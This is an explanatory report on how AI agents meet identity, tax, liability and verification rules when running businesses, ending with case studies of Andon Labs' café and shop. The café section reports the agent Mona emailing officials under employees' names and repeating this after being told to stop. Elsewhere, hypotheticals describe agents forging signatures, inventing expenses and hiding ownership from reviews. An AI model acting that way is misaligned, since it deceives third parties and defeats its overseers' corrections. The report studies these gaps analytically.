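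In the EU, a platform must report anyone who makes at least 30 sales of goods or earns more than €2,000 from them on the platform in a year. Under the American federal rule, a seller is reported only after exceeding both a threshold for number of sales and one for earnings. Somebody who sells a single camera for €3,000 is therefore reportable in Ireland but not under the American rule.

| | Notebook LLC | Irish notebook company |
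|---|---|---|
| The marketplace must report its sales from | The 801st notebook, in October | The 30th notebook, in the second week |
| If the company withholds its tax details | The marketplace withholds 24%, starting with the 801st notebook | The platform closes the account or freezes payments |
| Licence sales on the company's own website | Stripe reports them on Form 1099-K | DAC7 does not apply |

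The EU penalty is harsher but takes longer to apply. The platform must send two reminders and allow at least 60 days before it acts. It must then either close the account and stop the seller from registering again, or hold back all payments until the seller provides the details. A business run by an agent with no human behind it might survive a 24% loss, but it couldn't operate while all its payments were held back.

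The company couldn't avoid DAC7 by choosing an American marketplace, because a platform outside the EU that serves EU sellers normally has to register in a member state and report them there. Under US rules, a marketplace generally doesn't have to report a foreign company to the IRS if it pays the company abroad and has documents showing that the company is foreign.

DAC7 covers platforms that connect sellers with buyers, so it doesn't apply to licences the company sells on its own website. Other reports partly fill this gap. Since 2024, payment firms in the EU have had to report a business that receives more than 25 cross-border payments in a quarter, to help tax authorities detect VAT fraud. The Irish company sells 375 licences a quarter, so even a small share of foreign customers would put it over that threshold. Ireland also collects annual reports from firms that settle card payments.

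The Irish company is easier for a tax authority to notice but harder to connect to a person from the report alone. DAC7 doesn't require a company to name its owner or directors, so the Irish authorities would have to look them up in their own records. The American reports list the owner's personal tax number.

### Payments in cryptocurrency

New rules have closed part of a large gap in income reporting for cryptocurrency. American exchanges and other brokers that hold customers' crypto must report sales from 2025 onwards on a separate form, the 1099-DA. In the EU, the DAC8 directive has required crypto firms to collect their customers' tax details since January 2026, and the first reports are due in 2027.

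If customers paid for Notebook LLC's licences in crypto, the owner would probably sell the crypto on an exchange to get dollars for the printer. The exchange would report that sale, but the form would show only a $30,000 sale of crypto, and the IRS would have to work out that the money came from selling software.

Payments between private wallets can still go unreported, because there may be no firm in the middle to report them. The US Treasury wrote a rule that would have extended reporting to some *decentralised exchanges*, where people trade through software that never takes custody of their money, but Congress repealed it in April 2025. Bayern's cloud storage broker, which takes payment in crypto, might never appear in an income report if it could also pay its suppliers that way.

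### Whether reporting makes people declare more

The IRS says that reporting by third parties has been shown to improve compliance. Its estimates of the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time, are consistent with this. For 2014 to 2016, the IRS estimated how much income people misreported, depending on how much of it somebody else reported:

| Type of income | Share misreported |
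|---|---|
| Substantial reporting, with tax withheld, such as wages | 1% |
| Substantial reporting, without withholding, such as interest | 6% |
| Some reporting, such as capital gains | 15% |
| Little or no reporting, such as the profits of sole proprietors | 55% |

Reporting doesn't explain all of this pattern. An employee's wages are one figure on one form, while a sole proprietor has to add up many sales and expenses, which leaves more room for both honest mistakes and cheating.

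Two studies of what happened when tax authorities got new information are less encouraging. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied firms in Ecuador after the tax authority told them that their declared revenue didn't match other records. The firms declared more revenue, but for every extra dollar they also claimed 96 cents of extra costs, so the government collected little more tax. Slemrod and colleagues (2017) found that after the United States introduced Form 1099-K, the sole proprietors most affected reported higher receipts but offset much of the increase with higher expenses.

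The owner of Notebook LLC could do the same. The IRS would know about the $55,000 in sales, so the business would be hard to hide. But the IRS generally wouldn't receive a matching report of what the company paid its printer, so the owner could more easily hide how profitable it is.

### When an AI-run business pays its tax

Suppose the absent owner from the bank example also leaves the company's taxes to the AI agent. The agent keeps good records and prepares an accurate return, which the owner signs without reading. If the 1099-K forms match the return, the name matches the tax number, and the company pays what it owes, the IRS would have no reason to ask who had been running the company.

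The tax system exists to collect tax, so its reporting rules are designed to find hidden income. A business with an absent owner may report all its income, in which case these rules wouldn't reveal the owner's absence.

Reporting is better at exposing a stolen identity. If an agent opened the company's accounts in a stranger's name, the IRS would eventually see $55,000 of sales missing from the stranger's return and write to ask about them. Filing a separate return in the stranger's name wouldn't help, because the IRS would then have two returns for the same person. The stranger would have a strong reason to complain, although perhaps not until a year or two after the fraud began.

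A nominee would owe tax on profits they didn't receive, so they would have a reason to come forward if the agent left them with the bill. If the agent gave them the money to pay it, they might never complain, and the IRS would see only a small business that paid on time.

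## The signatory: duties a named human must attest to or answer for

When the notebook owner signs the company's tax forms, they put their name on a document, swear that its contents are true and risk punishment if they lied. The law treats these three things separately. Agreeing to a contract is also different, because many contracts need neither a signature nor an oath. Software can already make contracts for a company and apply its signature, but it can't swear an oath or be imprisoned.

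### Contracts that software makes

American law addressed automated contracts long before AI agents could run a shop. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted it. The act defines an *electronic agent* as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without human review. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knows about it. A federal statute, the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, also protects contracts formed by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person the contract would bind.

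If Notebook LLC's agent orders 1,000 notebooks when stock is low and the printer's software accepts, the company has a contract with the printer. In a similar example, the model law's official comments attribute both a computer's automatic order and the signature on it to whoever uses the computer. A signature still requires an intention to sign, but according to the comments, that intention can come from how people program and use the machine.

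That explanation suits a simple ordering program better than a modern AI agent. Proskauer imagines a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and gets 101 two-packs, which nobody intended. The order would probably still bind the user, who could try to recover the money from the tool's developer, though the developer's terms may well rule that out. The drafters foresaw software that could learn from experience and left the courts to adapt the definition.

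The model law gives more protection against mistakes made by humans than against those made by agents. A customer who accidentally orders 1,000 notebooks from the company's agent can cancel if the agent gave them no chance to correct the error. They must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. If the company's own agent makes the same mistake when ordering from a printer, the company generally has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

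In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also treated an AI agent as its user's tool. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI assistant can act for users on Amazon's website, under the main federal anti-hacking law. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges lifted an injunction against Perplexity because the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so its users were the ones accessing Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the court read "whoever" in the statute to mean a person, not a software tool.

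The case was about access to computers, not contracts, and the court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for the assistant's actions. It also noted that Amazon can still restrict its users through its terms of service.

Both the ruling and the model law assume somebody is using the software. That user can be a company, because the model law counts an LLC as a person. If the owner withdrew and the agent carried on, Notebook LLC could still be a party to the contracts, as long as it still existed. If the agent were acting for nobody, the printer would have no one to sue.

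Klungness and colleagues find it unresolved whether a consumer who gives an agent their bank details has authorised the payments it then makes. The federal rule they discuss protects only consumers, so it wouldn't help Notebook LLC recover payments made from its business account.

### Statements made under penalty of perjury

A purchase order commits the company to paying, but the signer of a tax return also attests that the facts in it are true. The federal electronic signature law allows people to make oaths electronically, but the signature must come from the person authorised to perform the act. The provision on oaths doesn't mention electronic agents.

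The U.S. *Internal Revenue Code* makes it a felony to wilfully sign a return under penalties of perjury without believing that it is true on every material point. The maximum sentence is three years in prison and a $100,000 fine, or $500,000 for a corporation. Wilfully helping to prepare a false return is also a felony, even if the taxpayer doesn't know it is false. A bookkeeper who invents expenses could therefore go to prison even if the client who trusted the bookkeeper does not.

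Convictions under this section are rare. *Fraud and false statements*, by TRAC, a research organisation that collects federal enforcement records, counts 94 in fiscal year 2026, apparently only up to March. Americans file well over 100 million individual returns a year, so a dishonest taxpayer has much more reason to expect a bill than a prison sentence.

British law on company filings is stricter about carelessness. It is an offence to send Companies House a materially false document without a reasonable excuse, and anyone who does so knowingly faces up to two years in prison. A director who let an agent file invented accounts, and never read them, might struggle to show a reasonable excuse. The penalty could still be small, as it was for the directors who skipped their identity checks.

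### When the company's debts reach a person

Suppose Notebook LLC hires a part-time assistant for $1,000 a month. It must withhold $76.50 for the assistant's Social Security and Medicare taxes and pay a matching $76.50 itself. The IRS's *Employment taxes and the Trust Fund Recovery Penalty (TFRP)* explains that an employer holds the withheld money in trust for the employee until it pays the government. If the agent spends the withheld money on printing for six months, $459 will be missing, not counting any income tax the company should also have withheld.

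The LLC owes the money because the IRS treats it as separate from its owner for payroll tax, though not for income tax. But the IRS can also recover the full $459, plus interest, as a penalty from a human who was responsible for paying it and wilfully failed to. The penalty doesn't cover the company's matching $459.

The IRS's *Trust fund recovery penalty* lists officers, partners, employees and anyone else with authority over the business's funds as people who can be liable. The IRS manual treats responsibility as "a function of duty, status and authority", so a job title alone doesn't determine it. Paying other bills before the trust fund taxes counts as wilful. The IRS doesn't have to pursue the company before the individual, according to *Trust Fund Recovery Penalty*, an outline from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin.

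An owner who did not know the agent was skipping payments would have a defence, although many courts treat reckless disregard as wilful. The owner would lose that defence if they found out and let the agent keep paying the printer first.

The owner is liable for the company's other debts only if they agree to be. Banks and landlords often ask for a *personal guarantee*, a promise to pay if the company can't. The law doesn't require one, and a parent company can sometimes give a guarantee instead, but a lender has little else to rely on when the borrower is a new LLC. If the owner guarantees a $10,000 credit line and the agent spends it on useless advertising, the owner must repay whatever the company can't, however carefully they supervised the agent. An agent's authority to make contracts for the company doesn't automatically let it pledge the owner's savings, so a careful lender will want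 the owner's signature.

Directors owe duties to their company. In a Delaware corporation these are mainly care and loyalty, and a director who makes no real attempt to oversee the business can be personally liable. The corporation's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith. A Delaware LLC can remove its managers' fiduciary duties, leaving only a contractual obligation of good faith and fair dealing.

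British directors must exercise independent judgement, which is hard to reconcile with approving everything an agent proposes. A court can disqualify an unfit director from running companies for up to 15 years, and breaking the ban is a crime. Disqualification, like a MATCH listing, would matter less to an AI agent that could find another nominee than to a person who wanted to start another business.

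### Going to court

If a supplier sues Notebook LLC in federal court, the company must appear through a licensed lawyer. The Supreme Court restated this long-standing rule in *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), and courts apply it even to an LLC with one owner. An owner who isn't a lawyer can represent themselves in their own case but not the company. Many small claims courts let an owner or employee appear for the company.

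An agent could research the case and draft the documents, but the lawyer has to sign them after making a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* describes a 2026 Tax Court case, *Clinco*, in which the judge warned that AI-invented legal authorities can make a taxpayer's case collapse.

The lawyer doesn't need to own or manage any of the company. But they have a licence to protect, which gives them a reason to check the agent's work. A nominee director may not have that reason.

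### Roles that only sound human

A company can fill some official roles that sound as though they require a particular human, such as registered agent in Delaware. Two European roles work in much the same way.

If Notebook LLC ships notebooks to customers in the European Union, product-safety law requires a responsible person established there. This person keeps certain safety documents available and deals with the authorities, and their contact details go on the product, its packaging or an accompanying document. An importer, a warehouse company or a firm hired for the purpose can fill this role.

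EU data-protection law also requires many foreign businesses that sell to people in the EU to appoint a representative there. It defines the representative as a natural or legal person, so a company can again do the job.

Somebody at the hired firm will have to answer letters from regulators, but may know little about Notebook LLC beyond what is in its file. These rules give the authorities an address they can reach, but do not put a human in charge of the business.

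### Why liability needs somebody with something to lose

The argument for holding a human liable is that people who could lose their savings, licence or liberty will try to keep the company within the law. As Knobel argues, these threats don't work on an AI agent. They work on a human only if that person knows about the risk, has something to lose and can change what the company does.

Fines and damages are a weak deterrent for people with little money, who may also be the most willing to lend their names as directors. Suppose somebody offers a nominee $500 to become a director. If she expects a 1% chance of having to pay $20,000, her expected loss is $200 and the offer looks attractive. At 5% it is $1,000, and she should refuse. But if she has only $2,000, a court can't take more than that, so even at 5% she expects to lose only $100. Prison could still deter people like her, but only if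 they expect prosecutors to catch them and prove intent.

Now compare this nominee with an owner who supervises the agent properly and with somebody whose identity the agent has stolen.

| | Owner who supervises | Nominee who never looks | Victim of identity theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts the agent makes for the company | Bind the company, not the owner | Bind the company, not the nominee | Do not bind the victim |
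| False tax return | A crime if they knew | A crime if they knew or deliberately avoided knowing | No crime by the victim |
| Unpaid withheld tax | Liable if they let other bills come first | Depends on their real authority over the money | Not liable |
| Personal guarantee | Must pay | Must pay if they signed it | Owes nothing if somebody forged the signature |
| When the threat can work | Throughout | Mostly before they accept the role | Never |

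These laws work best on an owner who supervises the agent, because that owner knows what it is doing and can cut off its access when something looks wrong.

A nominee can't count on ignorance as a defence. In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981), New Jersey's highest court held a director's estate liable for more than $10 million that her sons had misappropriated through the family's brokerage. She wasn't a hired nominee, but she had never read the brokerage's financial statements.

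A nominee is harder to hold liable for unpaid payroll tax, because the penalty depends partly on whether the person had real authority. If an AI agent controlled all the money and the nominee could not stop it, the IRS might find no human it could hold liable.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an electronic signature is attributable to a person only if it was that person's act, and evidence of forgery can rebut the claim that it was. Massachusetts Legislature's *Attribution of electronic signature; effect* contains the same rule. The identity-theft victim should therefore escape liability, but may first have to persuade a lender or the IRS that somebody else signed. The threat of liability can't have prevented anything, because the victim didn't know the business existed.

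### A false return that nobody read

Suppose the agent invents $8,000 of printing costs, which cuts the owner's tax by $2,000, and the owner signs the return without reading it. The owner still owes the $2,000 plus interest, and the IRS can normally add a 20% negligence penalty of $400.

The owner could ask the IRS to waive the penalty because they had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. Relying on a professional is a classic way to show this, according to Wood LLP, but software is a weaker excuse. *Taxpayer cannot blame software* (Smalley, 2017) describes a case in which the Tax Court refused to let a taxpayer blame a tax preparation program for his errors. *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (Gray Reed, 2025) describes another in which the court rejected the IRS's claim that software malfunctions can never be an excuse, though the taxpayer still got no relief.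 It is unclear whether relying on an accountant who used AI would be enough.

This owner didn't consult an accountant. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an IRS watchdog, has also warned in *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024) that AI may not answer complex tax questions accurately. The owner would probably have to pay the $400.

A felony conviction is much less likely, because a careless owner who assumed the return was correct didn't sign something they believed to be false. Prosecutors would have to show that the owner knew about the invented costs, or strongly suspected them and deliberately avoided finding out. An owner who noticed a suspiciously low tax bill and told the agent not to explain it could be convicted.

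The declaration on an individual tax return also says that the signer has examined it. An owner who signs without reading the return makes a false declaration, even if every figure is right. Prosecutors would be unlikely to bring a case over that alone, but the signed declaration undermines any claim that someone else was responsible for reading the return.

If a human bookkeeper had invented the costs, prosecutors could charge the bookkeeper with helping to prepare a false return. They could not charge the agent, because the offence applies to a "person". This means that nobody could be guilty of fraud even though the return was fraudulent, unless a human told the agent to cheat or knowingly helped it.

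Congress could narrow this gap by making it an offence to sign a false return without a reasonable excuse, as Britain does for company filings. That would give absent owners a stronger reason to read what their agents prepare, but it would also expose to prosecution many honest people who sign returns they don't fully understand.

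## One-time checks and continuing duties

A *one-time check* is a requirement that somebody meets at a single moment, such as showing a passport at sign-up. At best, it establishes that a certain human was present then. An owner who passed every identity check the business faced may still sign its tax return without reading it. A *continuing duty*, such as an employer's duty to hand over the tax it withholds from wages, stays on a named person or company for as long as the business runs.

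One-time checks and continuing duties can exist without each other. A British director who verifies their identity and then resigns has passed the check but no longer has a company to run. The owner of a Delaware LLC owes tax on its profits even if nobody has ever checked their face against a passport.

Neither a one-time check nor a continuing duty shows who makes the decisions. The notebook owner could pass a check by video call in January, stay liable for payroll tax all year and still leave every decision to an AI agent.

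### Real, here and in control

A check on a human can answer up to three questions:

- Is this person real? A bank can compare a name, date of birth and Social Security number with a credit bureau's records.
- Is this person here? That takes something live, such as a selfie to match against a passport, or a video call.
- Is this person in control? Somebody would have to find out who can overrule the software, and whether they ever do.

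Under FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), the person who opens a company's account at an American bank doesn't have to be one of its owners, and the owners don't have to appear in person. A photocopy of an owner's driving licence can be enough to verify the owner's identity, and someone else can send it.

In the same guidance, FinCEN also expects the company to name a high-level official who controls it, meaning someone who is responsible for how it operates and has access to information about its daily business. But the bank can usually take the company's word for this, and the official may have access to the information without reading it.

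The British definition comes closer to describing who actually controls a company. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) gives the example of a relative who no longer runs the family company but still approves its major decisions. The identity check confirms who the relative is, but not whether they approve those decisions.

### The requirements sorted

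The table covers the requirements Notebook LLC faces, plus the British and European rules that would apply if it formed or traded there. It leaves out roles that a hired company can fill alone, such as the EU's product-safety contact. It lists one-time checks first, then continuing duties, starting with the registered agent's human contact.

The European Union's *Article 26 Ongoing monitoring of the business relationship* (2024) requires banks to update their information on higher-risk customers at least once a year and on all other customers at least every five years. The new rules start in July 2027, and banks can update existing customers' files gradually, starting with the riskiest, according to Mondaq.

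| Requirement | Who imposes it | When it first applies | What triggers a repeat | What it can show | Who bears a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of formation | Delaware | Formation | Nothing scheduled | None of the three | The signer, if they lied |
| Identity check on directors and controllers | Companies House | Before appointment, or within 14 days for controllers | Nothing scheduled; a new role needs only the existing code | Real, usually here; in control on the company's word | Whoever fails to verify |
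| Responsible party's details | IRS | Application for a tax number | A change of control, within 60 days | Real; in control on the applicant's word | The person named, if investigators come looking |
| Web host's terms | Cloudflare | Before the site goes up | Agent spending above $100 a month | Real, on Stripe's word | The account holder |
| Bank's check on owners | FinCEN, through banks | First account at each bank | Facts that cast doubt, or the bank's own procedures | Real; in control on the company's word | The bank, and anyone who lied to it |
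| Processor's sign-up checks | Card networks and Stripe | Before the first payout | Sales thresholds, or a suspected change of owner | Real; in control on the company's word | The merchant, then the processor |
| MATCH search | Mastercard | Before an acquirer signs the merchant | A new application | None of the three | Listed owners, for five years |
| Seller verification | INFORM Consumers Act | 200 sales and $5,000 in 12 months | Certification once a year | Real, though perhaps only the company | The seller and the marketplace |
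| Trader verification | Digital Services Act | Before the first sale in the EU | Reason to doubt the details | Real | The trader and the marketplace |
| Video call | Amazon | Sign-up, if Amazon asks | Whenever Amazon asks | Real and here | The seller |
| Developer enrolment | Apple | Before publishing an app | Some renewals and changes of representative | Real, sometimes here | The developer |
| Developer verification | Google | Before publishing an app | A change of name or address | Real | The developer |
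| Registered agent's human contact | Delaware | Formation | A change of contact | Real | The company, which can lose its certificate |
| Monitoring of payments | FinCEN, through banks | Account opening | Runs continuously | None of the three | The bank |
| Updates to customer information | EU, through banks | July 2027 | One year or five, or a relevant change | Real; in control, partly on the company's word | The bank, and customers who don't answer |
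| Answers to card disputes | Card networks | First dispute | Each dispute | None of the three | The company, then the processor |
| Tax details for income reports | IRS | First payments from a marketplace or processor | A missing or mismatched number | Real | The seller, through withholding |
| Tax return | IRS | End of the first year | Every year | None, though the signer swears to have read it | The signer |
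| Withheld payroll tax | IRS | First wages | Each payroll | In control, after a failure | Whoever controlled the money |
| Director's duty of oversight | Delaware and British law | Appointment | Runs continuously | In control, if a case reaches court | The director |
| Appearance in federal court | US courts | First lawsuit | Each lawsuit | Real and here, but only the lawyer | The company |

Ten of the 12 one-time checks help show that a person or company is real, and a few of those also show that the person is present. Four cover control, but they normally rely on what the applicant or company says. Payroll tax and directors' duties provide a stricter test of control, based on what somebody did, but only after something has gone wrong.

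This is partly because control is harder to observe. A real person leaves records, and a camera can confirm in a minute that they are present. Control consists of decisions made over months, and nobody outside the company sees most of them.

A firm has the most leverage over a customer before it opens their account. Once the customer is paying fees, every further request risks annoying them, and the firm has little to gain from asking if the account looks ordinary.

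### A company sold a month after the check

Suppose the notebook business is a British company. Its founder verifies their identity, forms the company on 1 March and sells it on 1 April. A buyer who followed the rules would also verify their identity, so Companies House would learn of the sale within weeks.

A buyer who wants to stay hidden would leave the founder on the register. The next scheduled filing, the annual confirmation statement, is more than 11 months away. An agent with the founder's code could file it and falsely confirm that nothing had changed.

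If the founder instead sold Notebook LLC in February, the buyer would have 60 days to tell the IRS. The marketplace's yearly certification doesn't cover ownership, so it might not reveal an undisclosed sale. FinCEN says banks don't have to update customer information on a fixed schedule, and that a routine review doesn't by itself oblige them to ask about ownership.

The founder might be the first to notice, because the income reports would still carry their tax number and early the next year they would receive forms for sales they hadn't made. If the buyer was paying the founder to stay on as a front, the founder would ignore the forms.

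If the company opened its bank account in March and was sold in April, the new European rules would let the bank wait until the following March to update its information, even if it considered the company high-risk. That would be 11 months after the sale. For an ordinary customer, the gap could be four years and 11 months. The bank would have to act sooner if it learned about the sale, but the buyer is hiding it.

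### An owner who dies while the software keeps trading

Suppose Notebook LLC's owner dies on 1 May, two weeks after filing a tax return. The agent keeps selling notebooks and paying the printer. Delaware normally allows 90 days from the death to bring in a new member, but nobody at the state tracks that deadline.

The agent could complete most of the year's scheduled steps, including submitting the marketplace's annual certification and paying Apple's $99 renewal fee. But Apple might ask for identification at renewal, and Amazon might ask for a video call, which would end sales.

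The first scheduled step that strictly needs the owner is the next tax return, due more than 11 months after the death. The agent could sign it with the owner's electronic signature, but that would be forgery.

In most families, somebody would find out much sooner, probably from a bank statement, and tell the bank. The harder case is an owner who lived alone and never mentioned the business. The owner's estate could still be liable for what the owner did while alive, as in the New Jersey case about the brokerage. But there might be no living person who had agreed to answer for anything the agent did after 1 May.

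### An owner who stays but stops reading

This owner would pass everything in the table. They can hold up a passport on a video call, confirm their address to the bank and sign whatever the agent prepares. Within a year they would break one rule by falsely declaring on the tax return that they had examined it, and the IRS would have no way to tell.

Somebody would notice if the agent ran the business badly, but otherwise people might never find out that an agent was running it. Stripe might get in touch within weeks of a run of card disputes, and the IRS would eventually send a letter about unpaid payroll tax. The owner could deal with either problem in an afternoon and then go back to leaving the company to the agent.

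### The case for checking more often

Repeat checks make the most sense when somebody may have taken over a verified account. Anyone who steals the owner's password or buys the account avoids the original checks. Asking for the owner's address or tax number again would achieve little, because a thief may have both. A live selfie would be much harder for a thief to fake, and it would also expose an agent whose owner had died.

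Hidden sales are a weaker case. FinTech Global's *pKYC vs periodic reviews* notes that many low- and medium-risk companies get a full review only every three to five years, and that someone could buy a ready-made company soon after a bank approves it. If sales happen at random times, switching from five-year to yearly reviews cuts the average wait for the next review from two and a half years to six months. But the buyer could pay the founder to attend the review. More frequent checks would then make the arrangement more expensive and riskier, since the founder would have to agree to lie every year instead of once.

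In 2016, FinCEN called the opening of a new account "a relatively convenient and otherwise appropriate occasion" to get current ownership information. It ended automatic repeat checks in *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), though it still accepts that they may produce useful information. FinCEN says the checks fit poorly with a risk-based approach, but it doesn't estimate how many changes of ownership they had caught.

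Financial Services Perspectives warns banks against cutting back too far and points to TD Bank's $3.1 billion money-laundering settlement.

### The costs of asking again

The best-documented objection is cost. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2024) estimates that identifying and verifying a company's owners takes 80 minutes per new account. For 5.7 million such accounts a year, plus a small allowance for keeping procedures up to date, the total is 7.6 million hours and $373 million.

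These figures are rough. The 80 minutes is the midpoint of a range that a banking group suggested, and the number of accounts assumes that each of 15,221 institutions opens 1.5 company accounts every business day. In 2024 the American Bankers Association pressed for a higher estimate, according to the ABA Banking Journal. But the total includes checks on companies opening their first account, which banks still have to do, so ending repeat checks saves only part of it.

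At FinCEN's hourly rate, one check costs about $65. Doing one every year would cost about 0.1% of the notebook company's revenue, which seems tolerable. If the card processor, the marketplace, Apple and Google each also did a yearly check at the same cost, the total would be about $325 a year, plus the owner's time.

Full reviews of a customer take longer. A single corporate review can take 61 to 150 days, according to Fenergo research cited by FinTech Global. Fenergo sells software for this work. The time presumably includes waiting as well as working, and larger companies probably account for much of it.

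Repeat checks can also shut out honest customers. Asylum seekers, refugees and homeless people may have good reasons for lacking a standard identity document, as the European Union acknowledges in draft rules meant to reduce this risk. Someone who struggled to pass the first check would have to pass another every year. Under other draft EU guidelines, a bank that can't get updated information could restrict the customer's payments before closing the account. For a small shop, that restriction might be nearly as bad as losing the account.

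In *From recovery to balance*, a report by the Dutch central bank (De Nederlandsche Bank), four large banks reported dropping 7,700 customers in 2021 over the risk of money laundering or terrorist financing. They made up 0.17% of the banks' business customers and 0.02% of their private customers. The survey doesn't show how many of these customers had done anything wrong, or how many the banks dropped because of a periodic review. The central bank still concluded that banks should ask only for information that the risk justifies.

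Repeated checks also raise privacy concerns. American banks must keep the records of each verification for five years, so a bank that checked an owner every year would hold five sets at a time. The bank can limit what a hacker could steal by recording a description of each document instead of keeping a copy, and it already has the owner's Social Security number on file. Yearly selfies and passport scans would add more risk than these descriptions, especially if several firms collected them.

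### Fixed dates or warning signs

It is hard to say whether periodic reviews are worth these costs without good evidence of what they catch. Companies House cites an estimate that having every identity on the British register verified is worth £210 million to £400 million a year, but gives no figure for verifying people again. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) says that banks often base the interval between checks on a customer's risk. It adds that laundering has no direct victim to report it and can go undetected for longer than card fraud, so it is difficult to count what a review missed.

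Banks and regulators are moving away from fixed review dates. The Dutch banking association, NVB, has a standard for replacing routine reviews with ones that respond to warning signs. The EU's anti-money-laundering authority proposed something similar in June 2026, within the one-year and five-year limits. CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* lists changes of ownership, odd transactions and bad press among the triggers. Under the proposal, banks wouldn't automatically have to collect a new passport when the old one expired.

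The industry favors this approach, and the Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to AMLA consultation on Guidelines ongoing monitoring* (2026) also supports letting an early review restart the countdown to the next scheduled update. A review prompted by a warning sign in year four could then put off that update until year nine.

Checks triggered by warning signs work well against account takeover, because a thief usually has to change something, such as the bank account that receives the payouts. A live check at that moment would be a small burden on honest owners, since they rarely make such changes. But if an owner quietly sells the business and the buyer keeps the same bank account, email address and printer, there may be no warning sign, and only a check on a fixed date would make the bank ask about ownership.

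*Provable Compliance* (2026) proposes producing evidence of compliance for each transaction as it happens, which could include screening who owns and controls the parties. This evidence would be more current than a five-year-old file, but producing it would still require a reliable source on who controls each party.

None of these measures would detect an owner who has stopped reading, because that owner would pass a yearly selfie check as easily as the first one. Someone would have to ask the owner questions about the business, such as what it sold last month or why it changed printers. Even then, an owner with a minute's warning could get the answers from the agent.

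## What happened when AI agents met these checks

In 2026 several companies put AI agents in charge of real businesses, or of the paperwork needed to start one. In every case a willing person or company supplied the identity, so these cases mostly show how much of the administrative work an agent can do after that step.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put an AI agent called Mona in charge. Andon signed the lease, according to its co-founder's post as lukaspetersson, *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*. PBS reported that Mona started with a budget of a little over $21,000.

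Mona turned the lease into a list of tasks. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the critical ones included registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. Within days the agent had advertised jobs on LinkedIn and Indeed, rejected some candidates and arranged interviews. It hired two baristas, whom it manages over Slack.

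Legally, though, the baristas work for Andon. If the café failed, they would claim any unpaid wages from Andon, and the landlord would claim the rent. Mona never had to persuade anyone to deal with a business that had no human behind it.

The AI agent Mona could deal with some Swedish offices on its own but not others, depending on how they identify applicants. Many Swedish services ask people to log in or sign with BankID, an electronic identity that banks issue to individuals. Mona can't have one, so it relies on a human colleague for those services. But the police, who handle permits for outdoor seating, accept applications through a website that doesn't require BankID, and Mona applied there successfully, according to Andon's report (quoted in Willison, 2026).

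The first application included a poor sketch that Mona had generated without having seen the street outside. The police sent it back for revision, but Mona had been able to apply on the website without proving that a human was involved. Careful officials may stop a careless agent by reviewing its application, but a more capable agent would have sent a usable sketch the first time.

The agent Mona emailed officials in the alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon employee because it reasoned that they would answer a human faster. After Andon told it to stop, it did the same under a different employee's name.

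By this account, Mona wanted to save time and wasn't trying to get around an identity check. The café's real employees could have sent the emails themselves. The deception was very easy because an email shows only the name its sender typed. BankID would have made it much harder, since knowing a colleague's name isn't enough to log in as them.

The second incident is more worrying than the first because telling the agent to stop wasn't enough. An owner who gives an agent access to their accounts relies on the same kind of instruction, and that agent could put a borrowed name on a tax return or a loan application.

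Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, argues that Andon should have a human in the loop for any outgoing action that affects other people. That would probably have caught both the false names and the sketch. Andon would also be adding a human touchpoint that the police website doesn't have.

The café's commercial problems had little to do with identity checks. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times, placed ten orders with another supplier in 48 hours and bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. It did this with help from a nearby Andon employee, who handles the register and the technical side, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). By June, Andon had switched the agent from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, apparently to compare how the two ran the business.

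The café still wasn't making a profit in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Andon calls the café a controlled experiment in how agents fail, not a commercial venture, so losing money doesn't mean the experiment failed. But an absent owner who gave a real business to a similar agent might run out of money long before any bank or tax authority asked who was in charge.

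### A shop in San Francisco

Andon also has a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, which an agent called Luna has managed since it opened in April. Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* lists books, candles and tungsten cubes among the shop's stock. Andon signed this three-year lease as well, then handed it to the agent, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

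The rent is $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the whole lease. Luna received a company credit card and $100,000, enough to cover 13 months of rent if it spent the money on nothing else. Any landlord would want to know who owes the rest, and in this case Andon does.

In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the shop's first two weeks, Luna acknowledges that Andon provided the lease but adds that if the store fails, "it's my failure". That may fairly describe who makes the decisions, but Luna wouldn't be the one to pay, because it has no money of its own and a court can't order it to do anything.

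According to the post, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. It has access to a bank account, and it approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards without asking anyone. Yet it can't create an account on a discussion site such as Hacker News, even with permission. The post doesn't explain why.

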